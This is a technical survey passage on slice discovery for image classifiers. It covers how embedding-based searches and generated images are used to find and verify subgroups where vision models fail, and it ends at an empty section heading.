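The exponent $\gamma$ is the weight on errors. Suppose that 80% of the predictions in a slice are "car" and 20% are "truck", and that two trucks have identical embeddings, but one is classified as a car and the other correctly. If $\gamma$ is 1, the misclassified truck fits the slice four times as well as the other. Eyuboglu and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 10, which makes it fit $4^{10}$, or about a million, times as well. The weight has to be large because an embedding usually has more than a hundred numbers, which would otherwise outweigh the label and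 the prediction. The researchers advise lowering $\gamma$ if the slices look incoherent and raising it if the classifier does well on them.

Domino starts each slice from one combination of label and prediction, such as trucks classified as cars, so that a slice doesn't mix different errors. It fits 25 slices, many of which consist of correctly classified images, and returns those where the mix of predictions differs most from the mix of labels.

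To describe a slice, Domino averages the embeddings of its images and subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class. For trucks in snow, this should remove "truck" and leave something close to "snow". Domino then searches a long list of phrases for the one whose text embedding matches best. For ImageNet, the list came from the 10,000 most frequent words in English Wikipedia. In tests on photographs with a known subgroup, the subgroup's name or a synonym ranked first in 35% to 41% of cases and in the top ten in 49% to 57%, depending on the type of failure.

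### Other ways of grouping errors

Three other methods differ from Domino in how they form groups. GEORGE, published by Sohoni and colleagues in 2020, compresses the embeddings to a few dimensions and clusters the images of each class separately. Spotlight, by d'Eon and colleagues, searches for a region of the embedding space where the average loss is high. The region must have a minimum size, set to 2% of the images in Domino's tests, or it would shrink to a handful of errors. Because Spotlight uses only the loss, it can't distinguish missed trucks from cars mistaken for trucks. PlaneSpot, by Plumb and colleagues, takes its embeddings from the classifier's last hidden layer and adds the classifier's confidence as an extra dimension. It ranks slices by error rate times number of errors, which favours large slices.

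None of these methods measures directly whether the images in a slice belong together. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, propose such a measure. They link each image to its $k$ nearest neighbours by CLIP embedding, setting $q_{ij}=1$ if image $j$ is among the neighbours of image $i$ and 0 otherwise. The compactness of a slice $\hat S$ is

$$\mathrm{MC}(\hat S)=\frac{1}{|\hat S|}\sum_{i,j\in \hat S} q_{ij},$$

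the average number of an image's nearest neighbours that are also in the slice. The idea is that images of one kind may lie along a curved surface in the embedding space, so that two of them can be far apart in a straight line but connected through a chain of similar images. In CelebA, compactness always rose when the researchers moved from a broad group, such as all blond people, to a narrower one, such as blond men. Variance, an ordinary measure of spread, did not always fall as it should have.

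The search gives every image a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 and solves

$$\max_{w}\ \sum_i w_i\, l_i+\lambda\sum_{i,j} w_i w_j\, q_{ij}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_i w_i\le \alpha n,$$

where $l_i$ is the loss on image $i$, $\lambda$ the importance of compactness, $n$ the number of images and $\alpha$ the largest share of them that the slice may contain. The images with the highest weights form the slice. To find another slice, a developer removes the first one and repeats the search. The method needs only a loss for each image, so it also works for programs that locate objects. In street scenes, it found a slice of pedestrians on which the detector did much worse than usual, and the sampled images all showed night.

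On CelebA, the classifier was 33.8% accurate on the slice of blond people, compared with 76.4% on all blond people, and the sampled images from the slice were all of men. This matches a failure already known from group labels. On chest X-rays, the classifier was 31.5% accurate on the slice of ill patients, compared with 45.5% on all ill patients, and the sampled images were all frontal views. This does not establish that the classifier does worse on frontal views in general, because the search was more likely to select frontal views with a high loss.

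### A benchmark of planted failures

Eyuboglu and colleagues planted failures to measure how often a search finds them. For each setting, they altered a training set by making a subclass rare (1% to 10% of its class), strengthening the correlation between the label and another attribute, or giving some images of a subclass the wrong label. They then trained a classifier and kept the setting if the classifier underperformed on the chosen subgroup by their ten-point margin. This produced 1,235 settings, of which 984 used photographs, 221 chest X-rays and 30 recordings of brain activity.

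The main score is precision at 10. The evaluator takes the ten images that a method ranks as most typical of a slice and counts how many belong to the planted subgroup. If seven do, precision at 10 is 0.7.

Domino, the best method of 2022, accurately identified the planted subgroup in 36% of the settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Only 202 of the settings contained a rare subgroup, while 706 contained a spurious correlation, and precision was generally lower on the rare subgroups. For spurious correlations, a far simpler method that sorts images by label and prediction, without using embeddings, often did as well as Domino or better.

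In tests on photographs with trained classifiers, CLIP embeddings gave nearly 15 points higher precision than the classifier's own internal features did. Embeddings from BiT, a network trained on images alone, did as well as CLIP's.

Yu and colleagues compared four methods on 886 published settings from the same project. The table gives precision at 10:

| Method | Spurious correlation | Rare subgroup | Wrong labels |
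|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |
| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| Manifold compactness | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |

The new method also has the highest compactness in all three settings, but this is weak evidence in its favour because the method maximises compactness. The precision figures are better evidence because they are based on subgroup labels that the search did not use.

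Planted failures make an easy test. Every setting contains a subgroup on which the classifier does clearly worse. That subgroup follows a class or attribute that someone had already labelled, so it has a name and an embedding probably captures it. When a method returns several slices, the benchmark counts only the one that best matches the planted subgroup, whereas a developer has to examine all of them without knowing which, if any, reflects a real failure.

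The test is too hard in one respect. A trained classifier may have genuine failures besides the planted one, and a method gets no credit for finding them. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore added settings with simulated predictions, where errors outside the planted failure are random. As they expected, precision was often higher in these settings.

### Stating a failure in words and then testing it

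A cluster of images means little until someone describes it, and the description may be wrong. Several methods instead start with a description and measure how the model does on images that fit it. AdaVision, which Gao and colleagues presented in 2022, is an interactive tool that uses CLIP to retrieve test images matching a person's description of a suspected weak group.

*LADDER* (2024) describes a method for finding attributes whose absence is associated with errors. Its standard example is a collapsed lung without a chest tube. Images of a class that lack an attribute form an error slice if their error rate is much higher than that of the whole class. The method finds such attributes by relating images to language through a model that embeds both.

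In *HiBug2*, Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) use a language model to list visual attributes that might matter for the task, tag the images with them and search for combinations of tags with high error rates. They acknowledge that some tags will be wrong, but argue that a few misplaced images hardly change the average of a slice (the images that share a combination of tags). This is reasonable for large slices, but in a slice of ten images, three wrong tags can change the error rate by 30 points.

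Tags also have trouble with relations between objects. "Bicycle" and "person" don't express that a person is standing in front of the bicycle. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, therefore use full sentences, and apply them to object detectors, which must find each object in a picture as well as name it. Their method works as follows:

1. A language model reads a description of the task and proposes conditions that might cause errors, such as "bicycle at night".
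2. A vision-language model captions regions in a sample of the images, and the language model turns recurring details into further hypotheses.
3. The vision-language model judges how well each object fits each hypothesis.
4. The method keeps a hypothesis if errors become more likely as the fit improves.

For the third step, the model answers yes or no to whether the region fits, and its internal scores $z$ for the two answers give a number between 0 and 1:

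$$c=\frac{e^{z(\text{yes})}}{e^{z(\text{yes})}+e^{z(\text{no})}} .$$

#### The GESD benchmark

To test the method, Zhang and colleagues built GESD from more than 12,000 public images. Three researchers studied the errors of four object detectors and defined 21 kinds of failure, including dumpsters that look like trucks. They defined another 21 for a segmentation model, which outlines objects. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching errors to these definitions. The detection results were:

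| Top images counted | HiBug2 (GPT-5.2) | HiBug2 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | GH-ESD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.66 |

With ten images, the better method reaches 0.73 and the other reaches 0.63. With five images, the gap almost disappears if both methods use the same language model. FACTS, a clustering method that Zhang and colleagues adapted to detection, reached only 0.28.

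Most of GH-ESD's score came from the language model's general knowledge. Hypotheses based on the task description alone scored 0.62, while those based on the captions alone scored 0.21. A language model can quickly list known difficulties, such as darkness and partly hidden objects. The low score for the captions suggests that finding a weakness peculiar to one dataset is much harder.

GH-ESD also produced a shorter list to examine. It returned 102 hypotheses, 74% of them relevant to a defined failure, while HiBug2 returned 3,666 combinations, 36% of them relevant. But Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the GH-ESD hypotheses and also rated relevance for both methods, so the comparison may favour GH-ESD.

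The test in the fourth step moves a window along the objects in order of fit, calculates the slope of the error rate in each window and keeps the hypothesis if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2. This is lenient, because small windows can give steep slopes by chance. If five objects have fit scores of 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94 and the detector is wrong only on the last, the slope is 20. Zhang and colleagues also tried a stricter test, which requires a strong and statistically significant rank correlation between fit and error. It worked about as well, with a combined precision and recall score (F1) of 0.78 compared with 0.77, and would be the safer choice.

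GESD can't be used to measure how often scattered errors lead to false alarms, because Zhang and colleagues removed those errors, which real test sets contain. They replaced the detector's output with the correct answer for every object that belonged to none of the defined failures.

Scores also depend heavily on the benchmark. In the same paper, Domino reached a precision at 10 of 1.00 on Waterbirds and 0.90 on CelebA, but 0.24 to 0.27 on NICO++, a dataset that pairs many kinds of object with many contexts. GH-ESD reached 0.64 to 0.69 on NICO++. A high score on Waterbirds is therefore little evidence that a method will find a failure in a more varied dataset.

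### What people conclude from a slice

Before a developer can act on a slice, someone has to say what its images have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people who look at slices describe real failures. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognise objects in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and planted no errors. For each of five classes (airplane, train, giraffe, skis and broccoli), they took four slices from Domino, four from PlaneSpot and four sets of randomly chosen errors, for a total of 60 image sets.

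The 15 participants were computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning. Each saw 12 slices, without knowing which method had produced them. For every slice, they looked at the top 20 images, wrote down one group they believed the model did badly on, and marked the images that fitted that group. This gave 180 hypotheses, three for each slice.

To check each hypothesis, Johnson and colleagues then used CLIP to rank the test images of the class by how well they matched the written description. They looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that they judged to fit it. The people who selected the images did not know whether the model had classified them correctly. For 136 hypotheses they found at least 15 images, enough for a rough check. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points lower than on a sample of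 the class.

By this standard, 73% of the hypotheses from Domino slices were correct, compared with 49% from PlaneSpot slices and 35% from random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The standard errors were seven to eight percentage points, and the real uncertainty is probably larger, because three people described each slice and their answers are not independent.

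Participants found slices from both algorithms easier to describe than random errors. On average, they marked about 13 of a slice's 20 images as fitting their description, compared with about 9 of 20 random errors. But hypotheses that fitted more images were no more likely to be correct. The correlation between the number of fitting images and correctness was 0.06, not significantly different from zero. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses from the two algorithms.

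Participants also disagreed about what the slices showed. All three gave the same description, such as broccoli on pizza, for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, and all three descriptions differed for 30%. A team that relies on one person's description of a slice may therefore investigate a different failure than a colleague would have.

The shares of correct hypotheses changed considerably with the way Johnson and colleagues chose the images for the check:

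| Images for the hypothesis | Compared with | Domino | PlaneSpot | Random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to the description | Images closest to the class name | 73% | 49% | 35% |
| Closest to the description | The whole class | 53% | 41% | 20% |
| Closer to the description than to the class name | The whole class | 89% | 67% | 48% |

The ranking of the three methods stayed the same, so Domino's advantage over random errors seems solid. How often it leads to a correct hypothesis is much less certain. The images used to check a hypothesis also came from the test set that the algorithms had searched, so they could include the images that had suggested it. That would make the hypothesis look more accurate than it was.

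### Why a found slice needs fresh images

The missing link between coherence and correctness follows from how the search works. Suppose that a classifier is wrong on a share $e$ of all images in a subgroup. A search that prefers errors will take a misclassified member into the slice more readily than a correctly classified one, say $r$ times as readily. If it takes a share $s$ of the correctly classified members, it takes a share $rs$ of the misclassified ones. The error rate among the members in the slice is then

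$$e_{\text{slice}}=\frac{rs\,e}{rs\,e+s(1-e)}=\frac{r\,e}{r\,e+1-e}.$$

Suppose the classifier gets 10% of trucks wrong, whether or not they are in snow. With $r=5$, the error rate in the slice is 36%, and with $r=20$ it is 69%. The slice may contain only trucks in snow, and its description may be perfect, even though snow does not affect the classifier's error rate. Domino's large weight on errors can produce a high $r$ because it separates misclassified trucks from correctly classified ones that look the same.

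The slice has the same error rate as the subgroup only if $r=1$, meaning that the choice of images doesn't depend on the classifier's errors, or if the classifier gets all members right or all wrong. So a developer has to write down the subgroup's description, collect new images that fit it without regard to whether the classifier gets them right, and measure the error rate on those.

The fresh images can be new photographs or held-out images that the developer set aside before the search. The developer shouldn't select them with Domino's slicing function, because it uses the label and the prediction as well as the embedding and so would favour errors. A person or program that sees only the image and the description avoids this problem.

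The choice of comparison images can also bias the result. When Johnson and colleagues took the 100 broccoli pictures that CLIP ranked closest to the phrase "a photo of broccoli", the model recognised 88% of them, compared with 58% of all broccoli pictures. CLIP probably ranks pictures higher when the object is in full view. A developer who used CLIP to collect pictures of broccoli on pizza and compared them with all broccoli pictures could miss a real failure, because the retrieved pictures would be easier than average. Using CLIP to collect both groups reduces this bias, though it may not remove it.

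Checking one hypothesis takes few images if the failure is large. Suppose the error rate is 10% on the class as a whole, and the developer confirms a failure if the classifier gets at least 20 of 100 fresh images wrong. If the subgroup is no harder than the rest, the chance of a false confirmation is about 0.2%. If its true error rate is 30%, the check will detect the failure about 99% of the time. A developer who tests many hypotheses this way has to correct for the number of tests, as with subgroups named in advance.

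Johnson and colleagues also suggest looking for counter-evidence. Many tools retrieve images similar to those that led to a hypothesis, and these tend to confirm it. Someone who suspects that a classifier fails on snowy images should also look at snowy images it got right. Several participants said it would have helped to see the model's results on more than the top 20 images.

### Failures missing from the held-out set

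A search can only find errors on images in the held-out set. If a subgroup makes up one in 10,000 images, a random held-out set of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing none of it. A few images usually aren't enough either. In a set of that size, Domino's 25 slices would average 400 images each, and Spotlight's 2% minimum would be 200 images. Five misclassified images of minivans in snow would probably go unnoticed in a larger slice of vehicles.

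Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, found that Domino's results depended strongly on the number of examples. They tested it on chest X-rays with planted failures, using test sets of 300 images in which 20% belonged to the weak subgroup. When wrong labels caused the failures, many searches that used only metadata found no valid slice. Precision improved for every type of embedding when the subgroup's share rose to 30%. A subgroup that makes up 20% of the test images isn't rare, so these tests were easier than a search for a rare subgroup would be.

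Methods that start from words can name a subgroup that the images don't contain. For example, Chen and colleagues designed HiBug2 to predict failures beyond the validation set. But nobody can test such a prediction without images of the subgroup. GH-ESD proposed that a detector misses cars largely hidden by trees, but had too few examples to confirm or reject this. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the coverage of the evaluation data limits a search.

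### Failures the embedding does not show

The search can also miss a subgroup that has many images in the held-out set. If two kinds of image have nearly the same embeddings, a clustering method can't separate them by appearance, even if the classifier fails on only one of them, and the errors will look scattered. This is a particular risk for rare subgroups in photographs, because CLIP is weak on concepts that are rare in its training data, so its embeddings may not distinguish the images a developer is looking for.

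Medical images show the problem most clearly. In one experiment by Liu and colleagues, a classifier for enlarged hearts had trained on very few positive examples taken from the side. Domino then searched for this failure using the image, the radiologist's report, the technical metadata or some combination of them. The researchers planted two other failures in the same way, and the table gives precision at 10 for all three:

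| Information used | Spurious attribute | Rare view | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.567 | 0.621 | 0.667 |
| Image and metadata | 0.638 | 0.761 | 0.687 |
| Image, report and metadata | 0.568 | 0.742 | 0.513 |
| Metadata | 0.538 | 0.909 | 0.364 |
| All errors, without a search | 0.472 | 0.301 | 0.672 |

For the rare view, metadata alone did far better than the image embedding. Metadata records the view directly, so its good score is expected. The embedding's much lower score is surprising, because front and side chest X-rays are easy to tell apart by eye. But the embedding also reflects many other differences between patients, and the method probably clusters images partly by those differences rather than by view alone.

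Adding information did not always help. In the experiment with wrong labels, combining all three sources scored below using the image alone, which did no better than taking all the errors without a search. The words in the reports were still sometimes useful. In that experiment, "portable" stood out in the slices. The word is connected, though not obviously, to the planted failure, which concerned frontal views, because portable machines take X-rays from the front.

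*Beyond Metadata* compares groups formed from image embeddings with the attribute on which a classifier's accuracy varied most. For retinal photographs, that attribute was the patient's age, and groups based on the image alone matched it for only 37.6% of images. The paper's method, CAPRA, learns to predict attributes such as age and image quality from the image, then adjusts these predictions using a small set of images with known metadata. Its groups matched age for 83.3% of images. The images therefore contained information about age that ordinary clustering did not capture.

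CAPRA has an advantage in this comparison because it learned the attributes the evaluation used. Someone must also choose these attributes, which brings back part of the problem slice discovery was meant to solve. On chest X-rays from CheXpert, where the main attribute was the direction of the X-ray beam, CAPRA matched it for 70.5% of images, slightly less than the 72.2% for image embeddings alone.

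Some failures may depend on properties that no one would think to name. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, argue that networks learn to ignore differences in sharpness, noise and processing, so that embeddings hide failures caused by them. They used a Fourier transform to split each X-ray into coarse and fine patterns, and averaged the strength of the patterns at each level of detail:

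$$\bar S(r)=\operatorname{mean}\big\{\,S(u,v)\;:\;u^2+v^2=r^2\,\big\},$$

where $S(u,v)$ is the strength of the pattern with horizontal frequency $u$ and vertical frequency $v$. A larger $r$ means finer detail. They then grouped images whose profiles had a similar shape, without using the classifier's errors or any embedding.

In one hospital collection, the classifier detected fluid around the lungs with an AUC of 0.835 overall and between 0.82 and 0.86 in every group defined by age, gender or view. When images were grouped by frequency profile instead, the AUC in the worst group was 0.645. A developer who tested only the recorded attributes would have missed this failure.

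But the worst group may not be a subgroup in the usual sense. Its AUC exactly matches the one Halimi and colleagues report for a category that merges all groups of fewer than ten images. It probably consists of images with unusual profiles, closer to outliers than to one coherent kind of image. In another collection, the same category had an above-average AUC for two of the three conditions. Looking at the images did not reveal what they had in common.

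Halimi and colleagues also did not run Domino on the same images, so they haven't shown that an embedding would have missed this group. But their results give developers a reason to repeat a search with more than one representation of the images, such as a general embedding, the available metadata and a frequency profile. A group that appears in any of them still has to pass the check on fresh images. If nobody can describe the group in words, the developer has to select the fresh images by a measurable property, such as the frequency profile.

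## Generating test images of subgroups missing from the data

When a held-out set has no images of a subgroup, a developer has to get them elsewhere. Web searches often fail for unusual scenes. In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) searched a large web collection for plates in various settings, and the results often lacked either the plate or the setting. Hospitals can't simply collect images from more patients in rare groups. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) describes a test set of chest X-rays with only 6 to 18 images in its smallest demographic groups.

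A text-to-image model can produce hundreds of images from a written description, or prompt. If the images are accurate enough, developers can use them to test a classifier on subgroups missing from the data.

### How PromptAttack works

PromptAttack, the method of Metzen and colleagues, searches for weak subgroups in five steps:

1. Someone who knows the application lists the attributes that may vary, such as weather and colour, and the possible values of each. All their combinations form the operational design domain, the stated range of conditions in which the system is meant to work.
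2. A program selects combinations so that every triple of values from different attributes occurs at least once.
3. A template turns each selected combination into a prompt.
4. The text-to-image model Stable Diffusion generates 16 images per prompt.
5. The classifier processes the images, and the program ranks the subgroups by their median loss.

For a subgroup $z$ and a true class $y$, the median loss is

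$$\hat R(z)=\operatorname{median}_{i}\;\big(1-f(y\mid x_i)\big),$$

where $f(y\mid x_i)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the true class on image $x_i$. To look for one particular mistake, such as minivans labelled as snowplows, the program ranks subgroups by the median probability of the wrong class instead.

A few bad images barely affect the median loss. Suppose that 3 of 16 images show no minivan and have a loss of 1, while the other 13 have a loss of 0.05. The mean is 0.23, but the median is still 0.05. The median can also hide a real weakness, because it is still 0.05 if all 16 images are good and the classifier is confidently wrong on 6 of them, with a loss of 0.05 on the other 10.

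### Minivans mistaken for snowplows

Metzen and colleagues applied the method to pictures of minivans and five ImageNet classifiers. They listed 4 viewpoints, 4 sizes, 13 colours, 6 kinds of weather and 15 backgrounds, which give 18,720 combinations. The program chose 1,230 of these that together include every triple of values from different attributes. At least 1,170 were needed, because colour, weather and background alone have that many combinations. The search used about 20,000 images, compared with 300,000 for the whole domain.

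This schedule, like one that covers just pairs, can miss failures that occur only with larger combinations of values. Any one complete combination had about a 1 in 15 chance of being tested.

All five classifiers recognised minivans generated from a neutral prompt with high confidence. But when the prompt described a small orange minivan seen from behind in front of a snowy forest, VGG16, an older network, labelled 25% of the images as snowplows, while the newer ConvNeXt-B did so for 1%. The weak subgroups also differed between networks. For ConvNeXt-B, the minivans most like snowplows were huge, purple and in a snowy field.

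With a third network, ViT-B/16, the researchers started from a rear view of a minivan and changed one attribute at a time. Making the minivan small or orange, or adding snow or a forest, did not hurt the network's accuracy. With all four changes, the network labelled 300 of 1,000 images as snowplows. A test that varied one attribute at a time would have missed this failure. Metzen and colleagues suggest that snowy forests and orange paint are more common in pictures of snowplows, and that a rear view hides where the plow would be. The viewpoint may matter less than the prompt implies, since many of the misclassified images show the minivan from the side.

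#### The check on 16 photographs

The researchers then used CLIP to find real photographs matching the prompt, removed unsuitable ones by hand and kept 16. ConvNeXt-B labelled 6 of them as snowplows, the fewest of any classifier, and VGG16 and ResNet-50 each labelled 8, the most.

Six errors in 16 photographs are good evidence that the failure exists outside generated images, because a classifier should almost never give this particular wrong answer for a minivan. How often the failure happens is much less certain, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 15% to 65%. That interval also assumes the photographs are a random sample of such scenes, but CLIP chose the closest matches.

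The sample of photographs is small, but it is enough to show that the generated images gave the wrong error rate for ConvNeXt-B. If the model's true error rate on the photographs were 1%, the chance of six or more errors would be below one in 100 million. A developer who had tested only ConvNeXt-B on this prompt would have seen a 1% error rate and probably not investigated further.

In a similar search on pictures of people, the researchers compared only the scores that two other networks gave to the classes "ape" and "homo". The networks scored "ape" higher for up to 25% of the images in some demographic subgroups, such as old African men with long hair.

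### Planting errors to test the search

Like Eyuboglu and colleagues, Metzen and colleagues tested their search on planted errors, but they planted them without retraining a classifier. They started with a zero-shot CLIP classifier for cars and trucks and added descriptions of a chosen subgroup, such as "red car", "car with forest background" and "van". Let $\phi_{\text{car}}$ and $\phi_{\text{truck}}$ be the similarities between an image and the two class descriptions, and let $\phi_{\text{planted}}$ be its lowest similarity to any of the added descriptions. The three probabilities are

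$$p_k=\frac{e^{100\,\phi_k}}{e^{100\,\phi_{\text{car}}}+e^{100\,\phi_{\text{truck}}}+e^{100\,\phi_{\text{planted}}}},$$

and the classifier answers "truck" if $p_{\text{truck}}+p_{\text{planted}}>p_{\text{car}}$.

Suppose a red van in a forest has similarities of 0.25 to "car", 0.22 to "truck" and at least 0.26 to each added description. The planted term is at least 2.7 times as large as the car term, so the classifier predicts "truck". A red sedan in a city matches only one of the added descriptions, so its lowest similarity to them is small and the prediction remains "car".

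The researchers planted 20 such errors, one at a time, in a domain of 100 subgroups and recorded how high PromptAttack ranked the right subgroup. Results were poor with very few images per subgroup and close to the best possible with 16. The search also did far better with Stable Diffusion 1.5 than with two later versions, which let the car's colour leak into the background. Realism mattered less, since the search still worked when the generator took only five steps to remove noise, which visibly damaged the images.

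As in the Domino benchmark, the planted errors are easy to find because they follow the listed attributes exactly. The experiment also can't show whether errors found this way would occur on photographs.

### Searching without a list of attributes

Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, start with the class alone. They generate many images from a prompt such as "a realistic photograph of a fly" and keep those that the classifier gets wrong. A captioning model describes these images, and the generator makes new ones from the descriptions. A description $z$ counts as a failure if

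$$P\big(f(x)\neq y \mid z,\,y\big) > P\big(f(x)\neq y \mid y\big),$$

meaning that the classifier errs more often on images of class $y$ that fit the description than on images of the class in general.

The method found that a ResNet-50 sometimes misclassifies flies on flowers as bees. The network classified 0.0014% of ordinary generated fly images as bees, compared with 0.72% when the fly was on a flower. Measuring the first rate took 1.4 million images. The pattern also appeared with another generator, DALL·E 2. With 30 images per prompt, the number classified as bees rose from zero to nine when the prompt mentioned a flower.

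An open search can find failures that nobody would have thought to list, but it rarely tests the kinds of images that the generator rarely produces. The method found that Persian cats were more likely to be misclassified as snow leopards when the background was green. It missed the effect of snow, which made this mistake five times as likely as it was with a green background. Metzen and colleagues measured this lack of coverage with 40,000 images generated from the prompt "An image of a car." Of the 100 combinations of colour, background and type of car they had defined, at least one made up less than 0.01% of the images. When the prompts named each combination equally often, every combination made up at least 0.5%.

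### Changing one thing and keeping the rest

Prompts can also change more of an image than the developer intended. Vendrow and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for images of plates in the grass, and an ImageNet classifier recognised only 2% of them. It failed mainly because the generated plates were almost always empty, while plates in ImageNet usually hold food.

To avoid such side effects, Vendrow and colleagues add a new word for each class to the generator's vocabulary. They adjust only the word's embedding, leaving the generator's weights unchanged, until prompts containing the word reproduce the training images of that class. They then use the word in ordinary prompts, such as "a photo of a [new word] in the grass". The generated images are new, not edited photographs, but they should differ from the original data only in the requested way.

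On images generated with the learned word for "plate", the classifier's accuracy was 90% with no special setting, 75% for plates in grass, and 6% for empty plates. Tests on a few real photographs of plates, with and without food, on a table and in grass, confirmed that the lack of food caused the errors.

PromptAttack uses ordinary class names, so a developer using it could blame the wrong attribute in the same way. Vendrow and colleagues' benchmark applies 23 changes one at a time, so it would miss a failure like the snowplow one. A developer could use learned words in PromptAttack's combinations.

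### Images that don't match the prompt

If the generator draws the wrong object, a correct answer from the classifier looks like an error. Wiles and colleagues estimate that the generator does this in 1.45% of images when the prompt is unambiguous. That is twice the rate at which the classifier labeled images meant to show flies on flowers as bees, so a few of those images could have shown bees.

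Metzen and colleagues argue that a few images lacking the requested object have little effect on the median, and that giving extra weight to the word "minivan" in the prompt makes such images rarer. They add that ConvNeXt-B correctly classified the minivan images that VGG16 labelled as snowplows, so the images probably did show minivans. They concede that none of this helps if most images for a prompt lack the object, and that only a person can reliably detect such cases.

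Automatic filters remove some bad images. Vendrow and colleagues discard images whose CLIP embedding is too far from that of the class name or the requested change. About 93% of images with no special setting passed, compared with 73% of those with snow, 48% with rain and 30% with a person next to the object. The filter may also remove difficult but correct images, since its threshold for the class would reject a fifth of the real ImageNet validation photographs, presumably including many unusual ones. In *SafeFix*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead filter images with a large vision-language model, then retrain the classifier on those that pass.

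Newer generators still have trouble with some requests. For *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), researchers generated images that contradict what people usually see and then checked them:

| What the image had to change | Accepted | Candidates | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 120 | 133 | 90.2% |
| Colour | 120 | 135 | 88.9% |
| Direction an object faces | 80 | 158 | 50.6% |
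| Position of two objects | 80 | 208 | 38.5% |
| Number of objects | 110 | 302 | 36.4% |

Some rejected images were ambiguous or of poor quality rather than wrong. Still, images failed on direction about half the time and only rarely on colour, which matters to a developer who wants to test viewpoint.

### Subgroups that are hard to describe or to draw

Some failures are easy to see but hard to put into words. Wiles and colleagues show a crayfish that the classifier mistook for a chainlink fence. The reason is obvious from the picture, but the caption describes only an orange crayfish with two antennae facing the camera, so new images generated from that caption may not be misclassified in the same way.

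One remedy is to control the image more directly. *Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline* (2023) reports that small changes in an object's pose or size can make an error disappear, and a phrase like "rear view" is too coarse to capture these changes. *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation* (2024) therefore specifies the layout of each street scene directly. Both papers tested object detectors.

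A harder problem is that text-to-image models also learn from web data, which has few images of rare subgroups. They can draw unusual scenes badly or far too often. About 1 in 10,000 crayfish is blue, but Wiles and colleagues counted 9 blue ones in 100 generated images. Images generated from PromptAttack's prompts for people behind a minivan often had no people in them. If a generator can't draw a subgroup, its images can't be used to test a classifier on that subgroup.

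Fitting the generator to real images of each subgroup can help, as *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification* (2025) proposes. One such technique, DreamBooth, works with three to five pictures of an object, so it suits a subgroup with only a few photographs. If a subgroup has none, its generated images still depend on what the generator already learned.

### Better-looking images are not always better tests

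Generated images tend to be typical examples, which makes them easy to classify. The ResNet-50 that Wiles and colleagues tested misclassified 0.1% to 0.9% of generated images of Persian cats, flies and crayfish, compared with 8% to 18% of real ImageNet test images of the same classes.

Newer generators may make this worse. For *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026), researchers trained a ResNet-50 on images from one generator at a time and tested it on real images and on new images from the same generator:

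| Training images | Accuracy on real images | Accuracy on generated images |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 73.0% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 28.2% | 77.6% |
| Flux-dev | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Qwen | 9.9% | 97.9% |

The classes are evidently much easier to tell apart in the newer generators' images than in photographs. The experiment concerns training data, but it suggests that a test set from such a generator would also be too easy, so a classifier that passes it may still fail on photographs of the same subgroup.

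### Newer methods

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to search for attributes that a classifier may rely on. The language model proposes an attribute, generates and edits images to test it, and revises the proposal if the classifier's scores don't fit. The researchers built five models that needed two attributes at once, such as a wooden bench on a beach, and the method found both attributes in four of them. On five models where either attribute was enough, it found both only once, probably because it stopped after the first. The method also indicated that CLIP recognises teachers partly by the classroom. The researchers score these findings on further generated images, so the scores don't show that the models rely on the same attributes in photographs. They also warn that the method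 is weaker on rare concepts because it relies on the quality of the generated images.

*DASH*, by Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), avoids that problem by using generated images only to search for real ones. It looks for pictures in which a vision-language model wrongly reports an object. The method adjusts the generator's input $C$ to minimise

$$-\log p_{\text{model}}(\text{yes}\mid q(C))\;-\;\log\big(1-p_{\text{det}}(\text{object}\mid q(C))\big),$$

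where $q(C)$ is the generated image. The first term pushes the model towards answering that the object is there, and the second pushes a separate object detector towards finding no such object. The method then retrieves similar images from a web collection, keeps those that cause the same error and checks whether their nearest neighbours do too. Across three models and 380 kinds of object, this and a simpler search with written queries produced more than 19,000 clusters with 950,000 images. One model, for example, saw leopards in pictures of beads.

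For PaliGemma, one of the three models, the generated queries led to 3,895 clusters and the written queries to 1,892. Generated images can therefore help find real failures that written queries alone would miss. The counts don't give an error rate, because Augustin and colleagues kept only images that caused an error. The approach also requires that the web collection contain real images of the subgroup.

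#### Estimating accuracy on small patient groups

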